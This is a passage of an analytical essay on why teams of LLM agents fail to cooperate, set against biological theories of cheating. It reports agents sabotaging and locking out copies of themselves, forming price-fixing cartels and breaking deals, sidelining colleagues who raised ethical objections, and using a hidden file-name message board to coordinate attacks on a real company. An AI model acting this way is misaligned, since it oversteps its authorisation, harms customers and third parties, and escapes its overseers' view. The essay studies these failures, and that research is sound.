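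The reply format makes it more likely that the agents' private thoughts are rationalisations of choices already made. In the published format, an agent lists its actions first and then explains its "complete strategy for this turn" in its private thoughts, although the researchers describe the thoughts as reasoning that comes before the actions. A reasoning model such as o3 does think before it replies, but the private thoughts are a separate summary of what it decided. They may still affect later choices, because each agent sees its own earlier thoughts in every round. An agent that explained one delay as bargaining could go on to bargain.

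### Three remedies

The researchers then tried the three changes described earlier: a $1,000 bonus for each fact sent, a three-step procedure for cooperating, and hiding the agents' revenue along with public system messages and their own past thoughts. The table shows how many tasks the agents finished per run.

| Model | No change | Bonus | Procedure | Hidden revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
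| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 | 156.8 | 117.1 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 | 128.8 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 | 166.4 | 118.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 25.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 | 139.8 | 112.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 | 164.8 | 161.8 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which Yadav's team takes as a sign that o3 had been able to help but lacked a reason to. However, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, the other two models the team describes as unwilling, gained more from the procedure than from the bonus, even though the procedure offers a selfish agent no reward.

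Even o3's score rose 83% with the procedure, although its agents answered 57% of requests with it and 60% without it. Their own work improved, as they submitted 73% of the tasks they could complete, up from 45%. With the bonus, they submitted 77% and answered 69% of requests. Much of o3's poor score therefore seems to come from its agents not submitting tasks they could complete.

The bonus results don't fit plain selfishness either. Agents earned the bonus for sending any fact the recipient lacked, whether or not the recipient had requested it. An agent could have sent all ten of its facts to all nine teammates in the first round and collected 10 × 9 × $1,000 = $90,000, as much as it would earn from nine tasks. o3's agents left about a third of requests unanswered even though each answer would have earned them the bonus. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had been cooperating all along, sent the most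 unrequested facts.

Rivalry is a poor explanation too. If o3's agents had been trying to beat one another, hiding the revenue should have raised their output a lot, but the gain was only about eight tasks, which is within the variation between runs. Hiding the revenue also made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, perhaps because its agents had been using the public information to keep track of the group.

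### Withholding that pays nothing

These agents gained nothing by withholding help, so they did not defect in the strict sense, which requires a gain. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines strategic withholding as withholding that raises the agent's own expected payoff at the system's expense.

The agents were not cheats in the biologists' sense either, since every group consisted of copies of one model and the o3 groups did poorly as a whole. A group that mixed models would be a better test. In the calculation above, an agent that never sent anything to nine perfect cooperators would finish about 20 tasks while each of them finished four, but it would be no better off than if it had shared. An o3 agent that withheld facts from generous teammates would therefore seem to be competing with them, whereas one that began to share would seem to have been trading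 cautiously.

Agents can also mislead one another without an obvious motive. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* describes a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived one another in 28.65% of messages, and agents with competing goals in 21.65%. If agents deceived mainly to gain an advantage, the competitors should have done it more. They did it less partly because they stopped talking and hoarded resources instead.

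### A market that was not there

o3 may have withheld facts because it took the company for a market. Words such as "trade" and "bargaining position" appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in its private thoughts and 14 times in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about once in Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One o3 agent wrote that a fact with a value of 100 would be "a great bargaining chip". The number was only the content of the fact, like a sales figure in a report, but the agent read it as a price.

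In a real market, waiting for an offer before handing over goods is ordinary prudence, not betrayal. Yadav and colleagues call the agents' market framing spontaneous, because the environment had no market mechanics or financial framing. But the published prompt could have suggested a market. It lists every agent's revenue in dollars, prints a "value" beside each fact, and tells agents to "transfer" facts on request without explaining that the sender keeps a copy. The o3 agent that wanted to "retain what I need" may have believed it would lose whatever it sent. The prompt also contains an example of an agent helping a teammate that had asked earlier, so not everything in it suggests trade.

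The researchers also published an example of what an agent sees partway through a run. In it, agents ask "What can you offer in exchange?" and promise to "trade generously". An agent that joined this conversation with no view of its own would probably start trading too. But the example contradicts itself. A notice confirms that the agent has received a department's budget, but the budget is missing from its list of facts, so the example may have been written for the paper rather than taken from a real run.

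A group whose agents insisted on direct swaps of facts would finish few tasks, even if no agent bore the others ill will. At the start of a run, the holder of a fact has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.65²) of needing at least one of the asker's ten facts for its own two tasks. Otherwise the asker has nothing to swap. If four different agents hold a task's four facts, all four swaps are possible only about 11% of the time (0.58⁴). Agents would do better if they traded through intermediaries or accepted favours in return.

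This explanation accounts for several of the results. A trader that received a request from software with no offer attached would wait. The $1,000 bonus would end the wait by paying for the fact, and an explicit order to send facts on request would rule out haggling. The explanation doesn't account for o3-mini's results, since its notes contain little market language, or for the finished tasks that o3's agents didn't submit.

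A detail in the prompt can divide a group even when nothing rewards the division. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that saw labels naming each teammate's model family split into factions, and groups used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled or invented them, and disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

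All eight of Yadav's models saw the same prompt, though, and Gemini and Claude did not start haggling. The market o3 set up must have come partly from the model itself, perhaps from training on tasks in which each agent had to look after its own score. A company that shows its agents a revenue figure could provoke the same habit, so the behavior could do harm even if it comes from a misunderstanding. To find out how much the prompt contributed, researchers could replace the dollars with a count of finished tasks, remove the word "value" and state that senders keep their copies. If o3 then shared freely, it had misread the situation. If it still held facts back, the conclusion that it was unwilling to help would be much harder to avoid.

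### Teams with one score, and newer models

Agents share information badly even when they have no revenue of their own to protect. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave teams legal, financial, medical and software problems and a single score for the team's answer. They identified the minimal set of facts needed to solve each problem. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were spread among the agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in source documents themselves.

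Some of the agents' silence came from how they were asked. When a coordinator questioned one agent at a time, it often asked a narrow question, and the agent answered only that. These teams fell furthest behind teams that took turns when one agent held most of the facts, and this extra gap disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinator's question with a plain invitation to contribute. Raising the message limit for GPT-5.5 agents from 32 to 128 tokens also increased success from 55% to 79%. In either case, an observer who saw only that a needed fact never reached the team could have blamed the agent that held it.

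An agent can also receive the facts it needs and fail to use them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish between choosing the relevant facts to send and using the facts received. In one of their tasks, an agent had to tell its partner which entry of a table it needed, and Google's small Gemma model left this out in 32 of 50 cases. In another test, a Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries and still gave the wrong answer in three of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right.

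Training can improve how agents collaborate. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), three models practised sharing, requesting and using facts in a toy environment. They then scored higher on average on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, though they still often repeated steps. Park and colleagues rewarded a small model only for the quality of the team's final decision, and the share of problems on which every agent spoke rose from 62% to 87%. This suggests that agents had stayed silent because they didn't know when speaking would help.

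Yadav's eight models date from 2025. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in a game where helping has a cost. An agent can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee to find out which of its partner's options is secretly unsafe. It can then warn the partner. To isolate the agent's choice, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that guaranteed team success if the agent helped and failure if it didn't. Helping then benefits the agent only if

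its share of the team's reward > 0.35 + the fee.

With an equal split between two agents, for example, an agent gains by helping as long as the fee is below 0.15. The models answered questions about these payoffs almost perfectly, so they understood the choice. Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping would leave it worse off, and Fable 5 in 98%. In their explanations, these two models sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from the unsafe option.

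Sol's behaviour fits the definition of defection better than anything in Yadav's experiment, because Sol understood that it could help and declined when helping would lower its own payoff. But Malenfant describes the private payoff as the objective assigned to the agent, so Sol may have been following instructions. Opus and Fable understood their own interest perfectly and still acted against it.

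Whether Fable helped also depended on its partner. When Malenfant replaced the script with another agent, Fable helped in 56% of games with no fee and 6% with a fee of 0.15. Sol still helped in 99% of games at the higher fee. The script had guaranteed that help would lead to success. With another agent, the team succeeded only if both agents chose safely, and each depended on the other's warning. Fable may have helped less because it expected its partner not to help, which would be a coordination failure that looks the same as selfishness in a log.

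## What agents do when their instructions conflict or coincide

All of Yadav's agents had the same goal, so their instructions could not have set them against one another. In August 2026, in the same series of experiments as its fantasy games, Anthropic gave three copies of one model instructions that could not all be carried out, and observed how much harm the copies did while trying to follow them.

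### Three languages for one program

The copies had instructions to rewrite the same Python back end, the part of a program that runs on a server, but one had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the back end ran on a fourth. At first, the copies did not know about one another. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and observed each run for four hours.

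Only one version could be live at a time, so the copies kept undoing one another's work. With every model, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own changes, and their attacks grew more aggressive.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one copy won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one withdrew; all three agreed to a truce; or the fight was unresolved after four hours. About 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved, and each model had dozens of unresolved runs. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

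The 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one copy won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

The truces also differed in their results for the people who had given the instructions. In many runs, the copies left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust copy, which expected to win, privately called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing the measure in its own favor. The Go and TypeScript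 copies accepted the result and gave up on their instructions.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents' deal dropped two of the three assignments. The complaint is fair, because copies that hold a contest choose the language themselves, whereas copies that stop and ask for a human leave that choice to people. For a user who needed the program in Go, the only advantage over the Rust copy winning by force would have been that nothing was damaged.

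### Where the fighting came from

The fight is easy to explain without supposing that the agents had goals of their own. The three copies were the same model, so their assigned goals must explain why one fought for Rust and another for Go. Anthropic had also deliberately made the instructions incompatible and given every copy enough control over the shared machine to shut the others out. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but the rates in the experiment can't show how often such fights happen in practice.

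The instructions only partly explain what the copies did. An instruction to rewrite a program does not authorise anyone to lock out others working on it. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy shoes, which carries unstated limits on size and price that any sensible person would respect. Likewise, a decorator told to paint a kitchen white who finds someone else painting it yellow would normally call the owner. The copies could have stopped to ask, and in many runs they eventually did.

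Some of them also seemed to recognise that they were going too far. A Mythos Preview copy considering locking the others out noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. An Opus 4.8 copy wrote afterwards that its peers had shown integrity and that it had behaved badly. In a wider assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

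In the experiment, copies of the same model fought for different languages when their instructions changed, and changing the model while keeping the instructions the same changed how the fights ended. So the goals came from the instructions, and how far an agent would go for them depended on the model. Developers train agents to finish tasks despite obstacles, and Anthropic observes that more capable models resolve more obstacles without help. An agent with this habit could easily treat a teammate with different instructions as an obstacle.

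It would be odd to call this defection, because the copies had no shared goal to betray and each stood to gain only the result it had been told to produce. Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict, but their definition covers only some of these runs. It includes a run that never settles but, as with a lone free-rider, excludes a run that one copy wins by force, since no loser could do better without the winner doing worse. A quick victory by force therefore scores better than a deadlock, because the calculation leaves out the damage to the losers' work and the wishes of the program's owner.

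The narrow-goals explanation fits the evidence better. Each copy knew only its own task, and the successful truces came after the copies recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. This changed what they knew, while their incentives stayed the same. But knowledge was not always enough. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. A useful follow-up would show every copy all three instructions at the start, which would rule out ignorance of the others' tasks as the reason if a model still fought.

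A lead agent that chose one language before work began would also have prevented the fight. *The Agents Called a Truce* adds that the lead needs actual control over the work. It argues that the chief executive in Anthropic's fantasy games made little difference because it was a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or manage a budget.

### Copies that all do the same thing

Copies of one model can also fail because they make the same choices too often. In one case, 18 of 30 agents named their branches "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those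 with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

This sameness did much more damage when the agents shared a scarce resource. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

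Agents that choose alike also make mistakes together. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of choosing a reckless strategy. If they choose independently, one of them will be reckless on average, and the chance that all ten will be is one in ten billion. If they always choose alike, there is a 10% chance that all ten will be reckless and a 90% chance that none will. The average number of reckless agents is the same in both cases, but a shared system that could survive one of them might not survive ten.

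When every agent floods the queue, none of them is cheating in the biologists' sense, because no agent is waiting its turn. The same holds for a public goods game in which every agent keeps its tokens. A single agent that flooded the queue while others waited their turn might well be a cheat.

It is harder to tell whether the agents defected. An agent that asks more often probably gets more jobs through, whatever the others do, so the queue has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. But the agents may never have considered one another. A programmer writing a script to wait for a free place might also make it check often, without meaning to crowd anyone out.

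Another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate, gives stronger evidence of failure by defection. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which cut their rewards sharply. They may have been trying to exploit one another. If each agent planned to cooperate for a while and then betray the others, the betrayals would have failed because they all had the same plan.

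Even a completely selfish agent should cooperate in this game if its copy is certain to choose as it does, because the two can then only both cooperate or both defect. The agents either did not reason this way or did not believe that a copy would make the same choice. They would have had some reason to doubt it, since copies only tend to choose alike, and 12 of the 30 agents did not choose the popular branch name.

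Miscoordination describes the branch-name case well enough, since the agents had compatible goals and got in one another's way. It fits the other cases less well, and the usual remedies for it may not work. When agents were choosing impressive projects, talking to one another did not make their choices more varied. More capable copies of the same model might choose a better answer but still all choose the same one. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

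Making the agents differ may be simpler, as Carlini did when he gave each one a random part of the Linux kernel to compile. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends limits that the agents can't change, such as a cap on each one's requests and a minimum wait between attempts. The cap would have protected the queue whether the agents were selfish, thoughtless or just alike. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and not all be Claude models.

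### Sellers that agree on a price

In other cases the agents cooperate well, but in ways that harm other people. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and was tasked with maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

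Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price. But competing sellers' prices should end up close to the wholesale price, while colluding sellers' prices stay above it. A made-up example with four sellers and 100 buyers, who all buy from the cheapest seller, shows who gains and who loses.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of each other seller | Buyers pay in total |
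|---|---|---|---|
| All four charge 14 | 100 | 100 | 1,400 |
| A charges 13, the rest charge 14 | 300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| All four charge 13 | 75 | 75 | 1,300 |
| All four charge 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Seller A can triple its profit by undercutting the others, but if they follow, every seller earns less than before. A seller that keeps its price at 14 is cooperating, and one that drops to 13 is defecting. Buyers, however, pay less when sellers defect and pay the most when all of them cooperate. An engineer who tried to fix the team by making the sellers more trustworthy to one another would leave the public worse off.

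Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has seen AI models both cooperate and break deals when running simulated businesses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same busy street. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

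According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later proposed minimum prices and a division of products. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though the broken truces may not be the reason.

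These broken agreements are defection in the strict sense, or very close to it, because the agent evidently understood its cooperative arrangement and abandoned it for profit. But the arrangement was a cartel, and the agent had been told to pursue profit. Someone who counted defections would therefore penalize the model for the part of its behaviour that harmed its customers least.

The instruction to make money can't fully explain the collusion, because models that received it colluded to different degrees. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more than Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

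Some of the difference seems to come from training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson explains that Claude models began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in these tests after Anthropic trained them on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. He adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, though Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined price cartels, if less often than earlier models. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can change how an agent treats other agents even when its assigned goal stays the same.

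### Teams that are less ethical than one agent

Price-fixing agents collude even though they compete for profit, whereas the agents in Shen's study were on the same side from the start. In most tasks they worked as a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns emailing one another to produce a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based the ten client requests on conduct that American federal agencies had punished. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers built software.

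In one request, a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically, and included a plan to limit attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues scored the single agent 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics.

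A language model did the scoring, using criteria that Shen's team adapted from the guidelines Anthropic publishes for Claude. On the original ethics scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams across the consultancy requests. Some of that lead came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. Human annotators, who were ordinary people rather than ethicists, rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They also rated single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's gap on the same scale was somewhat wider (0.85 against 0.42), so it may have exaggerated the difference.

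Teams refused less often partly because they worked around anyone who objected. When an agent raised an ethical concern, agents with narrow tasks ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, while those willing to help kept passing their work along. Suppose four agents would each refuse half of all requests. If they decide independently and the willing ones carry on without the rest, the team refuses only when all four do, or one time in 16, even though no agent has changed its mind.

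Review did not help much either. One software task was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and the researchers had made false stories more popular. In one run, an agent devised a strategy to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen's team suggests that having a reviewer may lead each agent to scrutinize the work less, because each assumes that another will handle the ethics.

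None of these agents defected. The agent that stopped emailing an objector gained nothing for itself, and it helped the team do what the client had asked. Nor did the agents miscoordinate in the ordinary sense, since they met the business goal better than a single agent did. Shen's team describes the ignored warnings as coordination failures. Whether that is right depends on whether following the ethical guidelines was part of the agents' shared goal. The client asked only for profit, and the guidelines came from the models' training.

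In the fight over the back end, each instruction was harmless on its own, but the model went too far in carrying them out. Here the model tended toward restraint, and splitting up the work removed it. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents doing web searches or financial projections mostly did not. This supports the narrow-goals explanation, but another test counts against it. The researchers sampled 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents that differed in their hierarchy, their contact lists and the proportion of specialists. These features made little difference to ethics scores, and only the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much. If narrow roles were the main cause, teams made up largely of specialists should have scored clearly worse.

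Better models reduced the problem in some tasks. With Opus 4.5, the team's ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the consultancy task, and from 0.15 to almost nothing in a hospital task that set the cost of treatment against the risk of missing sepsis cases. In the news task it stayed at about 0.14, because Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount. The researchers found no comparable gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left a team less room to score lower.

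### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Unlike the consultants, who had instructions to work together, the agents in several 2026 incidents that Anderson reviews were meant to work separately. They found ways to communicate and together did things that nobody had authorised. Their behaviour was closest to collusion. It wasn't defection, because the agents helped one another, or miscoordination, because their efforts combined well. But calling it collusion explains only who was harmed, not why the agents banded together.

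OpenAI believes its agents deferred to others partly because it had trained them to work as subagents. Anderson worries that more training of this kind will make large-scale collusion more likely, because an agent that readily accepts a task from a group may drop the one its user gave it. But agents trained to hold too firmly to their own tasks may behave like the copies that fought over the back end. The right amount of deference also depends on the team. Yadav's company would have earned more if its agents had granted every request, whereas Shen's consultancy needed an agent to refuse.

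## What the comparison with cells takes for granted

Cells in a healthy body defer to the whole almost completely, so biologists who describe cancer as cheating have to explain how a cell could gain by doing anything else. Their explanation rests on three premises:

1. The parts have interests of their own, which can diverge from those of the whole.
2. The parts differ, and those that serve their own interests leave more copies.
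3. The copies inherit the behaviour.

If all three conditions hold, cheats spread unless something stops them, such as a body's checks on its cells. An "interest" here means whatever would increase the number of copies, so a cell can have interests without wanting anything.

Even cancer meets these conditions only for a while. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that a cancer cell's descendants die with the patient. Selection inside a tumour is brief and happens under changing circumstances, and a successful variant usually can't leave the body. They therefore distinguish cancer cells from cheats such as worker insects that lay their own eggs. The exceptions are a few cancers that pass from one animal to another, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, use "cheating" more broadly,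 for any breach of the body's shared rules that gives the cell a reproductive advantage, whether or not the behaviour evolved as a strategy. On either view, a cheating cell must leave more descendants than its neighbours, and a team of agents would need some equivalent of that advantage.

### Counting copies with the Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, found a way to write the effect of selection in one line. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it as a comparison between a group of parents and their offspring:

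change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z measures a trait of each parent, w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the change in the trait from parent to offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures transmission, meaning any change between parents and offspring that selection did not cause.

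Suppose an operator runs ten agents, two of which withhold facts. Let z be 1 for an agent that withholds and 0 for one that shares, so the average z is 0.2. The operator then starts a new group by copying agents from the old one. If every agent gets the same number of copies, w is 1 for all of them, the covariance between w and z is zero, and 20% of the new group withholds facts.

Now suppose the operator makes three copies of each withholder and two of each sharer, perhaps because the withholders finished their own tasks faster. The new group has 6 withholders and 16 sharers, so the share of withholders rises from 20% to 27%. The average number of copies is 2.2, so w in the equation is about 1.36 for a withholder. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.36 − 0.2 ≈ 0.07, which matches the rise. If the advantage lasted, withholders would make up about 94% of the group after ten rounds of copying.

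These figures depend on copies behaving exactly like their originals. If a third of the withholders' copies shared instead, the transmission term would be 0.2 × 1.36 × (−1/3) ≈ −0.09. That outweighs the gain from selection, so the share of withholders falls to 18%. Cheats can therefore leave more offspring than average in every generation and still become rarer, if enough of those offspring don't cheat.

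Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Here it shows what anyone who claims that cheats spread among agents has to demonstrate. In the teams of Cursor and Carlini, nobody copied agents according to how well each one did for itself. A lead agent that needs another subagent starts a fresh one from the same model, whatever the last one did. Withholding may be common in such a team, but it can't have become common by selection during the run. Selection also needs variation, so if all ten agents withhold, the covariance is zero however the operator copies them.

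### Why copies of one model should be the last to cheat

Cells in one body rarely have interests that diverge, and the reason is a condition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton discovered. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it, natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if

r × b − c > 0,

where c is what the trait costs the individual that has it, b is the benefit to others, and r is the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are numbers of offspring. Suppose that helping costs an animal one offspring and gives the recipient three more. Between full siblings, with r = 0.5, the result is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and selection favours helping. Between cousins, with r = 0.125, it is 0.375 − 1, and selection opposes it. Clones have r = 1, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, as *The Meaning of Death* notes of parasites that descend from a single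 cell.

Most animals grow from one fertilised egg, so their cells are clones. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, it makes no genetic difference to a cell in such a body whether it or some other cell produces eggs or sperm, because the same genes reach the next generation either way.

Copies of one model look like an extreme case of this, since they have identical weights (the numbers set by training). If relatedness worked on them as it does on cells, a copy of o1-mini would treat another copy's tokens as equal to its own. In Guzman Piedrahita's public goods game, leaving rewards and punishments aside, contributing a token cost a player about 0.77 of a token and gave the other six about 1.37 between them, so Hamilton's rule would favour contributing at any relatedness above 0.56. Yet o1-mini usually free-rode on its own copies. In Yadav's company, an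 agent lost nothing by sending a fact, so any positive relatedness should have been enough to favour sending it, but copies of o3 still left many requests unanswered.

Howe and colleagues explain that relatedness depends on whether two individuals share the gene that controls the behaviour in question, not on how similar they are overall. A new mutation has a relatedness of zero to the rest of the body, even though the mutant cell is almost identical to its neighbours, and this is how cancer can arise among clones. Instructions can play the part of the mutation in a team. The three copies that fought over Rust, Go and TypeScript had the same weights but different instructions. Different instructions can't explain the results for o1-mini and o3, however, because their copies had the same instructions as well as the same weights.

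More likely, Hamilton's rule doesn't apply to these models, because it describes what selection favours over generations, and nothing suggests that any process selected them for helping their copies. Body cells restrain themselves because, for hundreds of millions of years, bodies whose cells did so left more offspring, and being identical would not have been enough. The simulations in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* also suggest that selection did not produce current models' behaviour in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers calculated how a population that evolved by playing that game would respond to higher stakes. In all 80 versions of the calculation, unconditional defectors became more common. The language models, taken together, moved the other way, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

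Biologists would also expect mixed groups to have the most trouble cooperating. Leggett, Brown and Reece (2014) write in *War and peace* that cheats can proliferate when relatedness is low, whereas a clonal group of parasites should behave like a single organism. In Li and Shirado's games, however, groups of only o1 did worst. When identical agents fail to cooperate, that is therefore evidence against the comparison with clonal cells, even when it is also good evidence of selfish play.

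### Training that rewards individual credit

Selection could still happen before agents join a team, though among behaviours rather than agents. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which fits the Price equation if z describes a piece of behaviour and w is the factor by which training changes its frequency.

The behaviour that training favours depends on the reward. Anderson considers a scheme in which several agents work on one task and each earns reward according to how much it seems to have contributed. Agents could then score well by free-riding, claiming credit falsely or disguising their work so that others can't build on it. In automated research, for example, where agents can read each other's contributions to a shared codebase, training might reward them for making their own contributions hard to follow. This is a forecast about training that laboratories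 may adopt.

Experiments give it some support. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models from several families by having them play social dilemmas against themselves. With ordinary reinforcement learning, models from every family learned to play greedily in every game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out earning more than greedy players would, then drifted towards greed. In a game about dividing coins, the agents still told each other honestly what cards they held after training, but then proposed to take all the coins.

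The inheritance premise holds almost perfectly here, because a developer gives every copy the same trained weights. But shared weights also make the result unlike a tumour. A tumour starts with one mutant that can exploit the cooperating cells around it, whereas if a model is greedy, every member of the team is greedy from the start. The members then have no cooperators to exploit, and the team fails as the all-o1 groups did.

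### Behaviour that spreads through messages and memory

Agents also pick up behaviour from one another while they work. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used file names inside a compromised software system as a hidden message board. Some used exploits that others had posted, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

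An idea spreads among these agents when they notice it and find it persuasive, whether or not it benefits the agent that holds it. A useful trick can spread as easily as a selfish habit. Plain withholding spreads poorly this way, because an agent that keeps quiet gives the others nothing to imitate. Haggling can spread more easily, because asking for something in exchange puts the idea of a trade into the recipient's context.

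It is unclear how strong this effect was. Anderson thinks the agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their test, so the board may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving rather than converted others. In the Price equation, an idea that reaches only agents that already hold it doesn't change the average.

Whether such a habit outlives one run depends on what the next run starts with. Howe and colleagues explain that most animals begin as a single cell, so a mutation in that cell ends up in the whole body. A mutation in any other cell dies with the body unless that cell is an ancestor of eggs or sperm. Mutant and normal cells therefore seldom pass into the next generation together. Some flatworms reproduce by splitting instead, and a fragment can carry a mixture of cell lineages. Individuals from populations that only split carry more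 varied mitochondrial DNA than individuals from populations that reproduce sexually.

A team that starts each run from the same weights and prompt passes through a bottleneck as narrow as an egg, and whatever an agent picked up in the last run is lost. Teams that keep notes, such as Carlini's with its progress files, are more like the flatworm, because a fresh agent reads what earlier ones wrote and could adopt a bad habit along with the useful facts. Nothing suggests that Carlini's files did any harm. But the inheritance premise can hold only for teams with a lasting memory.

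### Generations of agents

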